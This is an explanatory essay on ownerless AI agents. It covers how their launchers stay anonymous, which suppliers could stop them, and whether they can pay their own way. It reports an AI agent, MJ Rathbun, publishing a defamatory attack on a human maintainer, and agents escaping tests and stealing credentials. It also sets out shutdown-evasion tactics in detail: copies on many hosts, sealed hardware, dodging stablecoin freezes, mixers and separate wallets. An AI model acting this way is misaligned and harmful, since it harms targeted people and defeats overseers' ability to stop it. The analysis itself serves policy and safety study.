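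Prosecutors also said that Sterlingov had bought the mixer's domain name through a chain of payments that began in his own financial accounts. On the day of the purchase, somebody in Gothenburg, the city of roughly 600,000 people where Sterlingov lived, logged in to a Liberty Reserve account associated with Bitcoin Fog.

Sterlingov had opened a Mt. Gox account in his real name in 2011, and 36 bitcoins went from it to an address outside the exchange. The government's expert traced them from there through several more addresses to Bitcoin Fog. The expert's diagram marked that first outside address with a question mark. If somebody else controlled it, the later payments weren't Sterlingov's.

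### How Sterlingov contested the evidence

Sterlingov says he used Bitcoin Fog but never ran it. Before the trial, he challenged expert testimony based on Reactor, Chainalysis's proprietary program that investigators use to analyse blockchain payments. US courts apply the Daubert test, which requires a judge to find an expert's method reliable before a jury may hear the results. The judge admitted the testimony (Money Laundering Watch, *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial*, 2024). According to Keely's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence* (2025), Sterlingov complained on appeal that the forensic evidence was circumstantial.

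The IP address was the weakest part of the government's case at the hearing. Experts have argued that it probably belonged to a VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses, so two strangers can appear under the same address. One appeal judge asked what basis the government's expert had for saying that the logins "likely" came from the same user, when the record contained no evidence of how often such overlaps happen by chance. A match is strong evidence only if they are very rare. The prosecutor cited the timing of the logins and the payments for the domain name, but didn't answer the judge's question about how often overlaps happen.

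Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, told L33tz and Baydakova that his client became the suspect because his was the only real name investigators could find. Whether or not that is true of Sterlingov, an investigation that starts from old records will tend to find people who were careless or had nothing to hide, and they may not have launched anything.

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Sterlingov's conviction. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable. It also found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to Washington, where prosecutors had brought the case although he lived in Sweden. The prosecutors relied on undercover agents who had used the mixer from Washington. One agent sent Bitcoin Fog an incriminating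 message and never got a reply, but a judge remarked at the hearing that he did get his bitcoin back. An operator who never replies to customers can still create evidence if the service processes their transactions automatically.

For the launcher of an agent, the age of the evidence matters more than the dispute about VPNs. The domain purchase dated from the very start of the project, and both Liberty Reserve and Mt. Gox had closed years before the arrest, yet investigators could still use their records. Those records would still have existed if the operator of Bitcoin Fog had handed it over to an immutable contract in 2012 and left the project. The developers of Tornado Cash did build their mixer on immutable contracts, but they worked largely in the open, so nobody had to search for Roman Storm before prosecuting him.

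### The creator of Bitcoin

At least one famous launcher has stayed anonymous. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin in October 2008, released the software in January 2009 and stopped writing to the other developers in 2011. Journalists and amateur detectives have proposed many candidates, and some people have claimed to be Nakamoto, but nobody has proved who Nakamoto is. The Bitcoin network has kept running without its creator, so Nakamoto is both a hidden launcher and an absent owner, though "owner" may never have been the right word.

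Nakamoto left a great deal of evidence: the code, a long public correspondence, private emails and the early record of the blockchain. Ending contact after little more than two years probably helped Nakamoto stay unidentified, as did leaving the money untouched. Researchers attribute roughly a million early bitcoins to Nakamoto, and almost none have moved, so there has been no withdrawal at an exchange to trace. A hidden owner who stays in contact and takes money out keeps producing new evidence.

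Nakamoto's anonymity doesn't show that a criminal could also stay unidentified. Releasing Bitcoin was not obviously a crime, and no government is known to have spent years using search warrants to find Nakamoto, as the US government did to find the operator of Bitcoin Fog. These cases also don't give a success rate. Launchers caught by the police appear in court records, and Nakamoto is famous, but nobody can count the obscure launchers who were never identified.

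### An agent whose operator nobody knew

In February 2026 an AI agent going by the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in Python. The agent had offered a small improvement to the code, which Shambaugh rejected because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to the article, a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog that accused him of prejudice.

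Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case on 12 February, noticed that the agent's profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji. These suggested OpenClaw, a program people use to run agents on their own machines, but didn't reveal whose machine it was. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, complained of "zero traceability" and reported that nobody had claimed the agent.

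Shambaugh then asked for help analysing the agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the public records. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. Such long activity was good evidence that a program was at work, but it didn't show who had started it. He also tried plotting the activity by time of day, which might have hinted at a time zone. But the agent was mostly responding to other people, and he thought the result reflected when American users were awake.

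The agent's own comments did not help identify its operator. In one, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it also appeared to name itself as that operator. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

Most of what the public knows about the operator comes from the operator. Shambaugh had invited the owner to write to him, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". According to the operator, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and used models from several companies so that no single company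 saw everything it did. The operator also said that they sent it only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared.

The operator's statement was posted on the agent's blog, which shows that its writer had access to the blog but not that the rest of the statement is true. Shambaugh thinks the operator can't be verified and notes that they had a reason to play down their part. He gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretending to be an AI wrote it. He bases this partly on typography. The operator's post has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes, so different authors probably wrote them.

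Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location and demographic background, but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody created a cryptocurrency token called RATHBUN. The token could have given the operator a motive, but Shambaugh suspects it was created by opportunists who had nothing to do with the agent.

MJ Rathbun always had an owner, though a hidden one. The operator could send the agent instructions throughout, told it to "act more professional" after the attack, and left it running for six more days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account then stopped posting on GitHub.

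The case also doesn't prove that such an agent is untraceable to everyone. Shambaugh had public data, a spreadsheet and some helpful readers, but no power to demand records from GitHub or from the companies whose models the agent used. A police force could have tried to get those records. According to AI Frontiers, the agents in the July breach of Hugging Face were eventually traced to OpenAI. But few police forces will spend years investigating a hostile blog post, so an operator who does modest harm may need to hide only from the victim.

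### What evidence an ownerless agent leaves

Compare an agent that a hidden owner still runs with one whose launcher has given it up completely:

| Kind of evidence | Hidden owner still runs it | Launcher has left for good |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and accounts from before the launch | Remains | Remains |
| Code and original instructions | Remains | Remains |
| Logins and messages after the launch | Keeps growing | Stops |
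| Payments to the owner | Keeps growing | None, if the launcher takes no share |
| What the agent stores or publishes about its origins | Owner may be able to delete it | Launcher cannot delete it |

A launcher who abandons the agent for good is harder to identify, mainly because investigators can't wait for a mistake in a later login and have no payments to trace. A launcher whose contract pays its author a tenth of the proceeds forever would lose much of this advantage.

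The last row describes a danger that the operator of an ordinary website hardly faces. MJ Rathbun published a post about its own configuration, including the document that described its personality, and the text largely matched what the operator had released. An agent with a good memory might also publish its first instructions or the name of an account that paid for it. A launcher who still had control could take such a post down.

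The launcher also can't control what other people remember. Some people have told Dean Ball that they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, so he is already a witness to their plans.

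## Who can still stop an agent that has no owner

After a launcher gives up control of an agent, other people still have some control over it, including the owner of the machine it runs on and the issuer of the tokens it spends. A careful launcher can arrange things so that none of these people can stop the agent alone. Enough of them acting together still could, because every agent needs computers and a way to pay for them. But it is hard for them to find the agent, agree to act and do so before it moves.

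### Three meanings of "cannot be stopped"

Someone who says that an agent cannot be stopped may mean any of these:

- The launcher cannot stop it.
- No single party can stop it.
- Nobody can stop it, even if many parties act together.

Of the claims that an agent can't be stopped, launchers can offer good evidence only for the weakest, that they can't stop it themselves. A developer who transfers an admin power to the zero address proves that she can no longer use that power, but a hosting company that never had it can still shut the agent down.

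Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" for the middle claim, and they accept that several parties together might stop an agent that one party cannot. Headlines tend to make the strongest claim, as in Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). The IC3 survey is somewhere in between. It defines unstoppable autonomous agents as ones that cannot be shut down, but it also lists detecting them and shutting them down, when no single party can, as an open research question.

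Who can stop an ownerless agent depends on how many suppliers it has for each thing it needs. The agent stops if every available supplier of any one necessity refuses it. An agent with a thousand possible hosts but only one source of money is therefore as easy to stop as that source is to cut off. No single party can stop an agent that has at least two suppliers for each necessity and can switch between them in time. The stronger claim, that nobody can stop it even by acting together, can't be true of a program that runs on physical machines, because the suppliers of those machines could jointly refuse it.

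| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | How the agent might get round this |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The company that provides it | Run an open-weight model |
| Machines | Their owners | Move, or keep copies running elsewhere |
| Valid attestations | The chip's manufacturer | Use another maker's chips, or do without |
| Dollar-pegged tokens | The issuer | Hold other cryptocurrency |
| Ordinary currency | Exchanges | Pay suppliers in cryptocurrency |
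| Transactions on a blockchain | Validators, if nearly all of them agree | Use another blockchain |
| A public account or website | The platform or domain registrar | Open another, or avoid the public |

An agent has to set up and pay for each of these alternatives before it needs them. For example, having the private key to a second wallet doesn't help if that wallet is empty.

### The model and the machines

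An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't depend on the model's developer, who can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded, but it has to copy the model's weights when it moves to a new machine. Costanza's model has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes.

An agent that can move between hosts can survive the shutdown of its machine only if it has some warning or another copy is already running. If it runs on only one machine, the machine's owner can stop it by switching the machine off without notice.

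The IC3 survey cites two sets of tests of whether models can copy themselves. In one, models created separate, working copies of themselves on the same machine. In the other, models tried to copy themselves onto outside infrastructure. They managed many of the individual steps, such as renting servers from cloud companies and writing programs that spread themselves, but could not complete the whole sequence and had particular trouble with identity checks. Models have improved since then, so the failures caused by lack of skill may be out of date. Identity checks are a different kind of obstacle because they require a person, which an agent with no owner doesn't have.

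The person who launches an agent can open accounts for it in advance, but this leaves records that may later identify that person. The agent can also use decentralized compute networks, where anyone can run a job without prior authorization, as Hu and Rong explain.

Machine owners on such a network may not know which job is the agent they want to stop, because they can't see inside a TEE. Suppose a court orders an owner to stop a particular agent. If nothing outside the TEE identifies it, she can be sure of obeying only if she stops every sealed job on her machines, including the lawful ones.

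Attestations that convince outsiders that the launcher has no control over an agent also make the agent easier to recognise, because a marketplace could refuse any job with the same program hash. A slightly altered program would get past the ban, but a contract that accepts only the original program would reject it.

The machine owner can also attack the TEE. Server TEEs are weakest against people with physical access, and on a decentralized network every host has it. Somebody who extracted the agent's private key could send its money elsewhere and sign messages in its name. If the agent keeps its key in several TEEs in case one machine fails, more strangers have a chance to extract it.

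Chip manufacturers have less direct power. According to Hu and Rong, they cannot access a TEE they have sold. But outsiders trust an attestation only because the manufacturer vouches for the chip. If the manufacturer withdrew support for a type of chip, programs inside those chips would keep running, but people would have reason to stop trusting their attestations. TEE_HEE could have kept posting. An agent like Costanza, whose contract pays only for decisions that come with a valid attestation, would be more affected, though how much would depend largely on whether the contract checked that the manufacturer still supported the chip. Every lawful business using the same chips would also have to replace them or accept weaker evidence.

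### Fooling the agent

Outsiders who can fool the model may not need any supplier's help to stop the agent. Hu and Rong mention manipulating an agent by inserting false entries into its memory or corrupting the prompts it receives. An attacker might persuade an agent to give away its money, which is roughly what players tried to do to Freysa.

An ordinary owner can fix a weakness in an agent after the first theft, but if nobody can change the agent's program, thieves can keep exploiting the same weakness. Running many copies doesn't help much, since they all share it. The IC3 survey notes that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others, so even copies that use different models may have the same weakness.

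A launcher can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. Someone who fooled Costanza could make it donate or invest badly, but could not make it send its whole treasury to an address the contract didn't already allow. But this restriction also makes the agent less useful to a launcher who wants it to adapt.

### Money that an issuer can freeze

Many agents will probably hold stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. The IC3 survey reports that x402, which lets websites charge agents for each request, and similar payment systems rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins. An agent whose rent is set in dollars but paid in cryptocurrency can plan ahead if it holds stablecoins, whereas the price of ether may fall sharply before the rent is due.

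The two best-known stablecoins are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. Each is a smart contract that records how many tokens every address holds, and its issuer can block particular addresses. An agent whose address is blocked still has its private key but can no longer use it to spend the tokens there. According to the survey, both companies freeze tokens in response to sanctions.

A stablecoin's issuer is a clear exception to the idea that no single party can stop such an agent. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, note that stablecoin contracts allow freezing and confiscation, and they suggest using this power against harmful agents. For example, an issuer could hold an unusual payment until a human approved it through a phone app that checks a fingerprint or face, though they warn that an agent might deceive someone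 into approving. Earlier in the paper they write that nobody can ever freeze an account on a blockchain, which is a fair description of an address holding ether or bitcoin, since these have no issuer.

An agent can protect itself by keeping its savings in ether and buying stablecoins just before each payment. The issuer would then have only a few minutes to freeze a small sum, but the agent would lose money if ether's price fell. The agent could also use a stablecoin without a conventional issuer, such as DAI, if its suppliers accepted it.

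An exchange that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money can demand identification and refuse a customer, and a company that keeps private keys for customers can refuse to sign their transactions. Marino and Juels describe three ways to avoid these controls: exchanges with lax checks, stablecoins that suppliers accept directly, and mixers. An agent that pays its hosts in cryptocurrency might never need an exchange.

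The agent's hosts probably need to exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money, since they have electricity bills. If exchanges refused deposits traceable to the agent's address, hosts would have a reason to refuse its business or charge it more. Mixers weaken this pressure by hiding where the money came from. The agent would also have to avoid linking its new address to its old one, which could happen if it used both to pay for the same machine.

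The companies that give an agent its public presence can act more simply. X can suspend its account, and a domain registrar can disable its web address. Either step might ruin an agent that makes its money by entertaining followers, but would not affect one that only trades on a blockchain.

### How validators can block a transaction

Even an agent that holds ether needs somebody to process its payments. Ethereum transactions take effect when the network adds them to its record in batches called blocks. Specialised firms called builders assemble most blocks from waiting transactions. For each new block, the network randomly selects one validator, the proposer, who chooses among the blocks that builders offer. The proposer sees who built each block and how much payment it offers, but usually not the transactions inside.

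Hu and Rong argue that validators cannot single out particular contracts without violating the protocol's rules and facing economic penalties. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contradicts this. A proposer can offer any block that meets basic requirements such as the size limit, and so can leave a transaction out, although doing so achieves very little unless almost everyone does it.

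To see why, suppose that a share *c* of proposers refuse to include an agent's transactions and the rest are willing. Each new block then has a probability of 1 − *c* of coming from a willing proposer, so the average wait is 1/(1 − *c*) blocks. Ethereum produces a block about every twelve seconds:

| Share of proposers refusing | Average wait in blocks | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 24 seconds |
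| 90% | 10 | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 20 minutes |

The calculation assumes that proposers willing to include the transaction receive a block containing it, which requires at least one willing builder. A two-minute delay would hurt a trader competing for a price, but an agent paying its monthly rent could tolerate a delay of twenty minutes.

Validators could go further and reject any block that contained the agent's transactions, whoever proposed it. If a large enough majority did this, the few willing proposers could no longer help the agent. Validators could also agree to a rollback, which restores the blockchain to an earlier state. Marino and Juels note that Ethereum has had at least one. People who object to such a change can keep running the old version, which splits the network in two. A full rollback would be a drastic way to deal with one agent, because it would also cancel every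 other payment made since that earlier state.

Some blockchains halt without anyone trying to stop them. According to the IC3 survey, Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other blockchains have had several. An ordinary fault may stop an agent launched on a less reliable network, at least for a while.

### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

The US sanctions on Tornado Cash are the best-measured attempt to stop something that nobody controlled. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury barred Americans, and anyone in the United States, from transacting with the mixer. It said people had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The sanctions were in force for more than two years, whether or not the Treasury had the legal power to impose them, and people had to decide how to respond.

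Brownworth and colleagues treated the announcement as a natural experiment. They compared activity before and after it among the people using the mixer, the builders assembling blocks and the proposers choosing them. They found no sign that users had anticipated the sanctions, which makes it more likely that the announcement caused the changes that followed.

Transactions across the pools fell by about 72%, and the number of different addresses using them also fell sharply. The total market value of TORN, the mixer's voting token, dropped by about 60% from a peak the day before the announcement, and by 33% over a window of about four weeks. The token's value and the mixer's use stayed low for the rest of the period studied.

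Meanwhile, the contracts ran as before. In *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, Levin, McDonald and colleagues quote the appeals court's observation that the pools "continue operating" and that the North Korean hackers the Treasury was targeting could still withdraw their money.

Brownworth and colleagues found that total deposits recovered to above their pre-sanctions level for every size of pool except the largest. A mixer hides each user among the others, so a fuller pool offers better cover. The researchers conclude that users still regarded Tornado Cash as a workable privacy tool. But the growing balances are somewhat ambiguous evidence. Balances grow when people put in more than they take out, and the sanctions had made it illegal for Americans to take anything out.

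Builders did not act together at first. The largest builders accounted for about 79% of the blocks in the study, and the weekly share of blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions were announced. An earlier study that Brownworth and colleagues cite found that the sanctions delayed these transactions by only seconds, as expected from the calculation above.

After a court ruled in the Treasury's favour in August 2023, several large builders began leaving out transactions from the mixer Tornado Cash. Just two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. Legal uncertainty had apparently kept some builders from excluding these transactions earlier. Once the ruling removed part of that uncertainty, a system that had looked widely distributed turned out to depend heavily on a few firms.

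Proposers behaved differently. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary by two of the same researchers, covers the ten largest, who validated over half of all blocks. In a month, some validated no blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, while others validated more than 700. Each kept roughly the same policy throughout, whatever the courts did. The two largest, which together validated about 40% of blocks, continued to accept Tornado Cash transactions. From August 2023, one firm, Titan Builder, built nearly all of their blocks that contained these transactions.

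The validators could easily have refused blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Proposers can't see what is in a block, but they can see who built it, and builders' policies were predictable. At least one of the ten validators consistently avoided such blocks. The others didn't appear to accept them for the money, since these blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the motive was philosophical, meaning that these validators thought a blockchain should process everybody's transactions. They may be right, though a large validator that had never set up a filter would produce similar data.

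The response was strongest among users, who were closest to the transaction, weaker among block builders, and weakest among proposers. A user knows what he is paying for and can imagine a prosecutor asking about it, while a proposer only picks the next block from a list. Governments that want to stop an agent will probably get further with its customers and suppliers than with the validators who process its payments.

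Tornado Cash was also harder to shut down than an agent would be. Its pools need only a working blockchain, and users pay for each transaction, so an unused pool costs nothing to keep. An agent that runs a model has bills to pay even when business is slow. If sanctions took away 72% of its customers, it might have to shut down even though nobody had touched its program or keys.

### Why acting together is difficult

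A group of suppliers could stop an agent that none of them could stop alone, but they would first have to know what to look for. Marino and Juels point out that an agent's addresses carry no name and that its activity may look like anyone else's. An agent trading tokens to raise money for an attack would look like thousands of ordinary traders until the attack. The IC3 survey adds that reputation systems can usually warn people about a badly behaved agent only after it has done damage.

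Timing is also a difficulty, because a copy that survives and has money can rent machines to replace the others. Suppose an agent keeps copies on ten machines, and each machine's owner independently has a 90% chance of switching off the right job on the agreed day. The chance that all ten succeed is about 35% (0.9^10). To reach a 90% chance of removing every copy, each owner would need a success rate of about 99%.

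Cutting off the money may be quicker. If all the copies draw on one wallet, the issuer can cut off their funds by freezing it. If each copy has its own wallet, the issuer has to find and freeze them one at a time. A launcher who wants the agent to last would prefer separate wallets, but one who wants regular income from it has a reason to keep a shared wallet.

Borders slow every step. The hosts, the token issuer and the validators may all be in different countries, and Hu and Rong say that no single country's laws fully apply to an agent on a global network. Countries can cooperate, as they did against the hosting company Zservers, but Zservers was a business with known administrators and a large group of servers in one city. An agent's hosts may be hundreds of people who have never heard of one another or of the agent.

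Hu and Rong also observe that a change to the underlying infrastructure may affect every agent that runs on it. They present this as encouraging because it gives regulators something to act on, but it is also a reason for regulators to hesitate. A marketplace that banned all sealed jobs would turn away companies that use them to protect medical records, and a token issuer that froze a mixing pool's address would lock up every depositor's tokens. Six lawful users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury a month after the sanctions.

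More precise tools are possible if someone builds them in beforehand. The IC3 survey discusses spending caps and "circuit breakers", which automatically suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. Marino and Juels propose kill switches for smart contracts that agents create, as well as reversible transactions. A launcher who wants an unstoppable agent will leave all of these out, so they would have to be part of the tokens, marketplaces or blockchains that the agent uses. Hu and Rong ask whether such infrastructure could respond to legitimate demands and still resist arbitrary ones. Someone would have to decide which demands were legitimate, and people built these networks largely so that no one would have that authority.

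Stopping the agent may not end the harm. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that, when told to increase its holdings, writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. If its hosts switch the agent off, the contract stays on the blockchain and can keep taking money from new victims. Hu and Rong note that if an agent's code is public, anyone can relaunch it after a takedown, even someone with no connection to the original launcher.

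How long an agent lasts may therefore depend mostly on how much trouble it causes. Nobody has a reason to organise ten hosts and a token issuer against an agent that posts poetry and pays for its hosting. If an agent steals hundreds of millions of dollars, governments, exchanges and its victims have a strong reason to cooperate, and each of its hosts has a reason to check what is running on their machines.

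## Whether an agent with no owner can pay for its own operation

An agent can run for months or years on money that its launcher leaves behind. It is much less certain that the agent can replace this money by selling something, because the best-known agents have depended on gifts and token speculation. Even a well-funded agent can stop working because an account expires or nobody repairs a fault.

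### Why an agent has bills when a contract has none

An agent has to keep paying for its computer even in a week without customers, whereas an immutable contract costs nothing to keep between calls and will still work for its next user after ten years without one.

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, describes a contract they built that can pay for its own growth. The contract sells digital collectibles that show its evolving form and uses the proceeds to fund copies of itself, as Suzuki explains in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026). Its makers ran it in 2022 on an Ethereum test network, where the currency has no real value, so the trial tested the mechanism but not whether people would buy the collectibles. Without buyers, such a contract makes no copies but stays on the blockchain, whereas an agent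 eventually loses the computer it runs on.

### A break-even calculation

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating costs. They count five costs: running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

The first of these is often the largest. Suppose a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory rents for $2 an hour. Rental prices vary a good deal, but the costs below change in proportion. A very large open-weight model might need eight such processors, which cost $16 an hour, or $11,520 for a 30-day month. Costanza's 70-billion-parameter model just fits on two, and an 8-billion-parameter model fits easily on one.

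The agent could instead buy answers from a company that runs the model. Qu and colleagues mention a reported cost of about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations.

| How the agent runs its model | Cost per hour | Cost per 30-day month | How long $50,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model, one processor | $2 | $1,440 | Nearly 3 years |
| 70-billion-parameter model, two processors | $4 | $2,880 | 17 months |
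| Very large open-weight model, eight processors | $16 | $11,520 | Just over 4 months |
| Paid service at the price reported for MiniMax M2.5 | About $1 | $720 | Nearly 6 years |

A paid service can be cheaper than renting even one processor because the company spreads the cost of its machines over many customers, whereas an agent with its own processor also pays for idle hours. The paid service is the cheapest arrangement here, but it is also one of the easiest to stop because the company can cut the agent off.

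Running extra copies to survive takedowns raises an agent's costs. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of agents persists if it starts new copies faster than outsiders remove old ones, but every copy has to rent a computer. Two copies of the 70-billion-parameter agent cost $5,760 a month, and the second may bring in no extra income.

Payments to the launcher raise the break-even point too. If a contract sends the launcher a tenth of all income, an agent with costs of $1,440 must earn $1,600 to break even. A launcher can avoid this by taking a share of profit instead.

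An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. Suppose the agent on one processor has an equal chance of earning nothing or $3,000 in any month. Its average income of $1,500 exceeds its costs, but if it starts with only one month's rent, it has a 50% chance of running out of money by the end of the first month. A business owner might cover a bad month from her savings or a bank loan, but an agent with no owner has only its reserves, unless somebody lends it money despite having no one to pursue for the debt.

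### How long an endowment lasts

The launcher can give the agent a reserve of money at the start. The number of months the reserve lasts is its size divided by the monthly gap between costs and income, so even a small income helps. For example, if the agent on one processor starts with $50,000 and costs $1,440 a month to run, earning $857 a month reduces the gap to $583, and the reserve lasts about seven years instead of three.

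An agent could run indefinitely on the returns from a large enough endowment. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, $432,000 would pay for one processor, and the eight-processor agent would need about $3.5 million. Both figures assume that the investments are safe, nobody steals them, and prices do not change.

Qu and colleagues write that the cost of running models is falling rapidly. If the cost of running the same model halved every year, all its future bills would add up to twice the first year's (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). The agent on one processor would then need $34,560 in total, less than Truth Terminal received from a single donor. Costs can't halve forever, since a machine always needs some electricity, but a launcher who is content with an old model may need much less money than if costs stayed at the first month's level.

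How often an agent runs its model can affect its costs more than the model's size does. Costanza's contract pays somebody to run the model only when it needs a decision. If a decision took ten minutes on two processors at $2 an hour each, it would cost about 67 cents, or $20 a month for one decision a day, before the operator's profit. One decision a day is enough for choosing a charity, but an agent that answers customers or trades against other programs needs to run its model far more often.

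Some agents run for a long time without paying rent. Hermes, the AI that reviewed the CNAS report on its own blog, runs unattended on a server in someone's house and writes that a man called Steve pays the electricity bill.

### Gifts and token sales

Truth Terminal, which Andy Ayrey launched in June 2024, is the most famous example of an agent that raised money. Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin and got no product in return. A token called GOAT later reached a peak total market value of $1 billion in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued this token, whereas Hu and colleagues attribute it to fans. The difference matters for judging what the agent could do by itself, but either way the money came from people who expected the price to rise or liked the joke.

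Someone who buys a translation from an agent wants the translation, and will pay for another if the first was good. A speculator who buys the agent's token wants to resell it at a higher price. Speculators can provide a lot of money quickly, but they may all leave at once, when the agent's own holdings of the token are also losing value.

Spore.fun, the platform whose agents sell tokens to pay for their computers and create successors, has the best published survival record. It launched on 25 December 2024. Each agent issued a token and had to raise the token's market value to $500,000 to earn the right to reproduce. An agent that missed this target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself and leave any remaining money to a common treasury.

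Hu and Rong examined the agents' transactions, interviewed two developers, and collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made on X between January and April 2025. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one members, making 13 descendants in all. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million, but its wallet held $114,072. At the illustrative prices above, the wallet balance would pay for one processor for six and a half years or eight for about ten months.

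Hu and Rong blame outside pressures for ending the family's growth. Some of the worst damage came from "snipers", people and programs that watched the agents' public wallets for signs of a new token. Each token's price rose as people bought it, so the first buyer paid the least. Snipers bought the initial supply in the same block as the launch, leaving little for ordinary buyers and draining the money meant to support the new agent. Hu and Rong say this wiped out the first generation, apparently meaning the first offspring, since the original agent survived.

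The developers responded with a patch that spread the launch over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair to them. A later version created candidates one at a time, abandoned any with suspicious early purchases, and announced a token's address only when the buying looked normal. These changes helped later generations survive, but people made them. If the launchers had really left, the agents would have had to solve the problem themselves or die out.

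The record doesn't clearly show whether agents can pay their bills, because developers rescued some agents and the rules could shut down others that still had money for rent. A general slump in joke tokens also hurt agents that depended on selling them. The survivor's wallet shows that speculation can fund an agent for a while, but the survivor had been running for less than five months.

Costanza relies on donations, which makes it more like a charity than a business. Donors can keep it running without expecting a profit. An agent funded this way would have to find other supporters if its donors came to disapprove of what it did.

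### Earning money from customers

There is much less evidence of agents earning enough from customers to cover their costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At that rate it would earn $857 in 30 days, the income in the endowment example above. A model that costs $1 an hour would cost $168 a week, leaving $32 for all other expenses. A week is also too short to show whether the income would last, since a website may stop paying for machine-written posts or readers may lose interest.

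EigenCloud says in *From wallet to company* that Sovra, a cartoonist agent it built, runs in sealed hardware, increases its own funds and reinvests its revenue without human help. EigenCloud has a commercial interest in the idea. Even if the claim is true, Sovra may not cover its costs, because an agent can reinvest all its revenue and still depend on someone else to pay for its operation.

The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark, tested agents on freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5%, or one project in forty. If each project paid $200 and each attempt cost $10, an agent with that success rate would spend $400 for every $200 it earned. It would break even at 5%, and at 25% it would spend only $40 to earn $200. A modest improvement in skill can therefore make an unprofitable business profitable, provided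 that customers tolerate the failures.

AI models have improved greatly since that test, so the 2.5% result is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. But it is hard to estimate what they could earn now, because benchmarks that count successful projects usually leave out the cost of running the agent. Qu and colleagues list the lack of tests that measure both revenue and cost as one of four remaining barriers. The other three are weak results in realistic paid work, errors that build up over long tasks, and the difficulty of adapting without breaking what already worked.

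Part of this April 2026 list is now out of date. The agents that escaped from cybersecurity tests that summer could evidently carry out long, difficult series of actions without human help. Those in the Hugging Face breach stole passwords and access keys, according to Hermes. But an attack only has to succeed once, so these cases don't show that an agent could satisfy customers and pay suppliers month after month, as a business must.

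The CNAS report's minimum requirements for a sovereign agent do not include acquiring resources. An agent funded by a gift could therefore meet them without earning any money, so the report's forecast that such agents will soon be possible could come true without anyone knowing whether they can earn an income.

Greater skill may not solve the problem, because other agents will have it too. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects competition to push down the price of online gig work until agents earn only enough to subsist. Between equally good agents, the one with lower costs can charge less. An agent with no owner may have to pay for sealed hardware and spare copies, while an ordinary company's agent needs neither and can rely on the company's money in a bad month. But an agent with no owner doesn't have to pay anybody a profit, and Ball suggests that some might work for very little just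 to keep running. He calls the eventual size of this labour market "deeply unclear". Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that must earn money to keep running may drift into illegal work if that pays better.

An agent without a legal identity also has trouble using a bank, so it needs customers and suppliers who deal in cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name several such suppliers, including OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Finding such customers is harder, since a small business that wants a logo may have no cryptocurrency and not want to buy any.

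### Upkeep without an owner

An owner does many small jobs that are easy to forget, such as renewing the web address, replacing a password, and updating the program when a website changes. A launcher can automate some of these jobs before leaving, but can't foresee every change.

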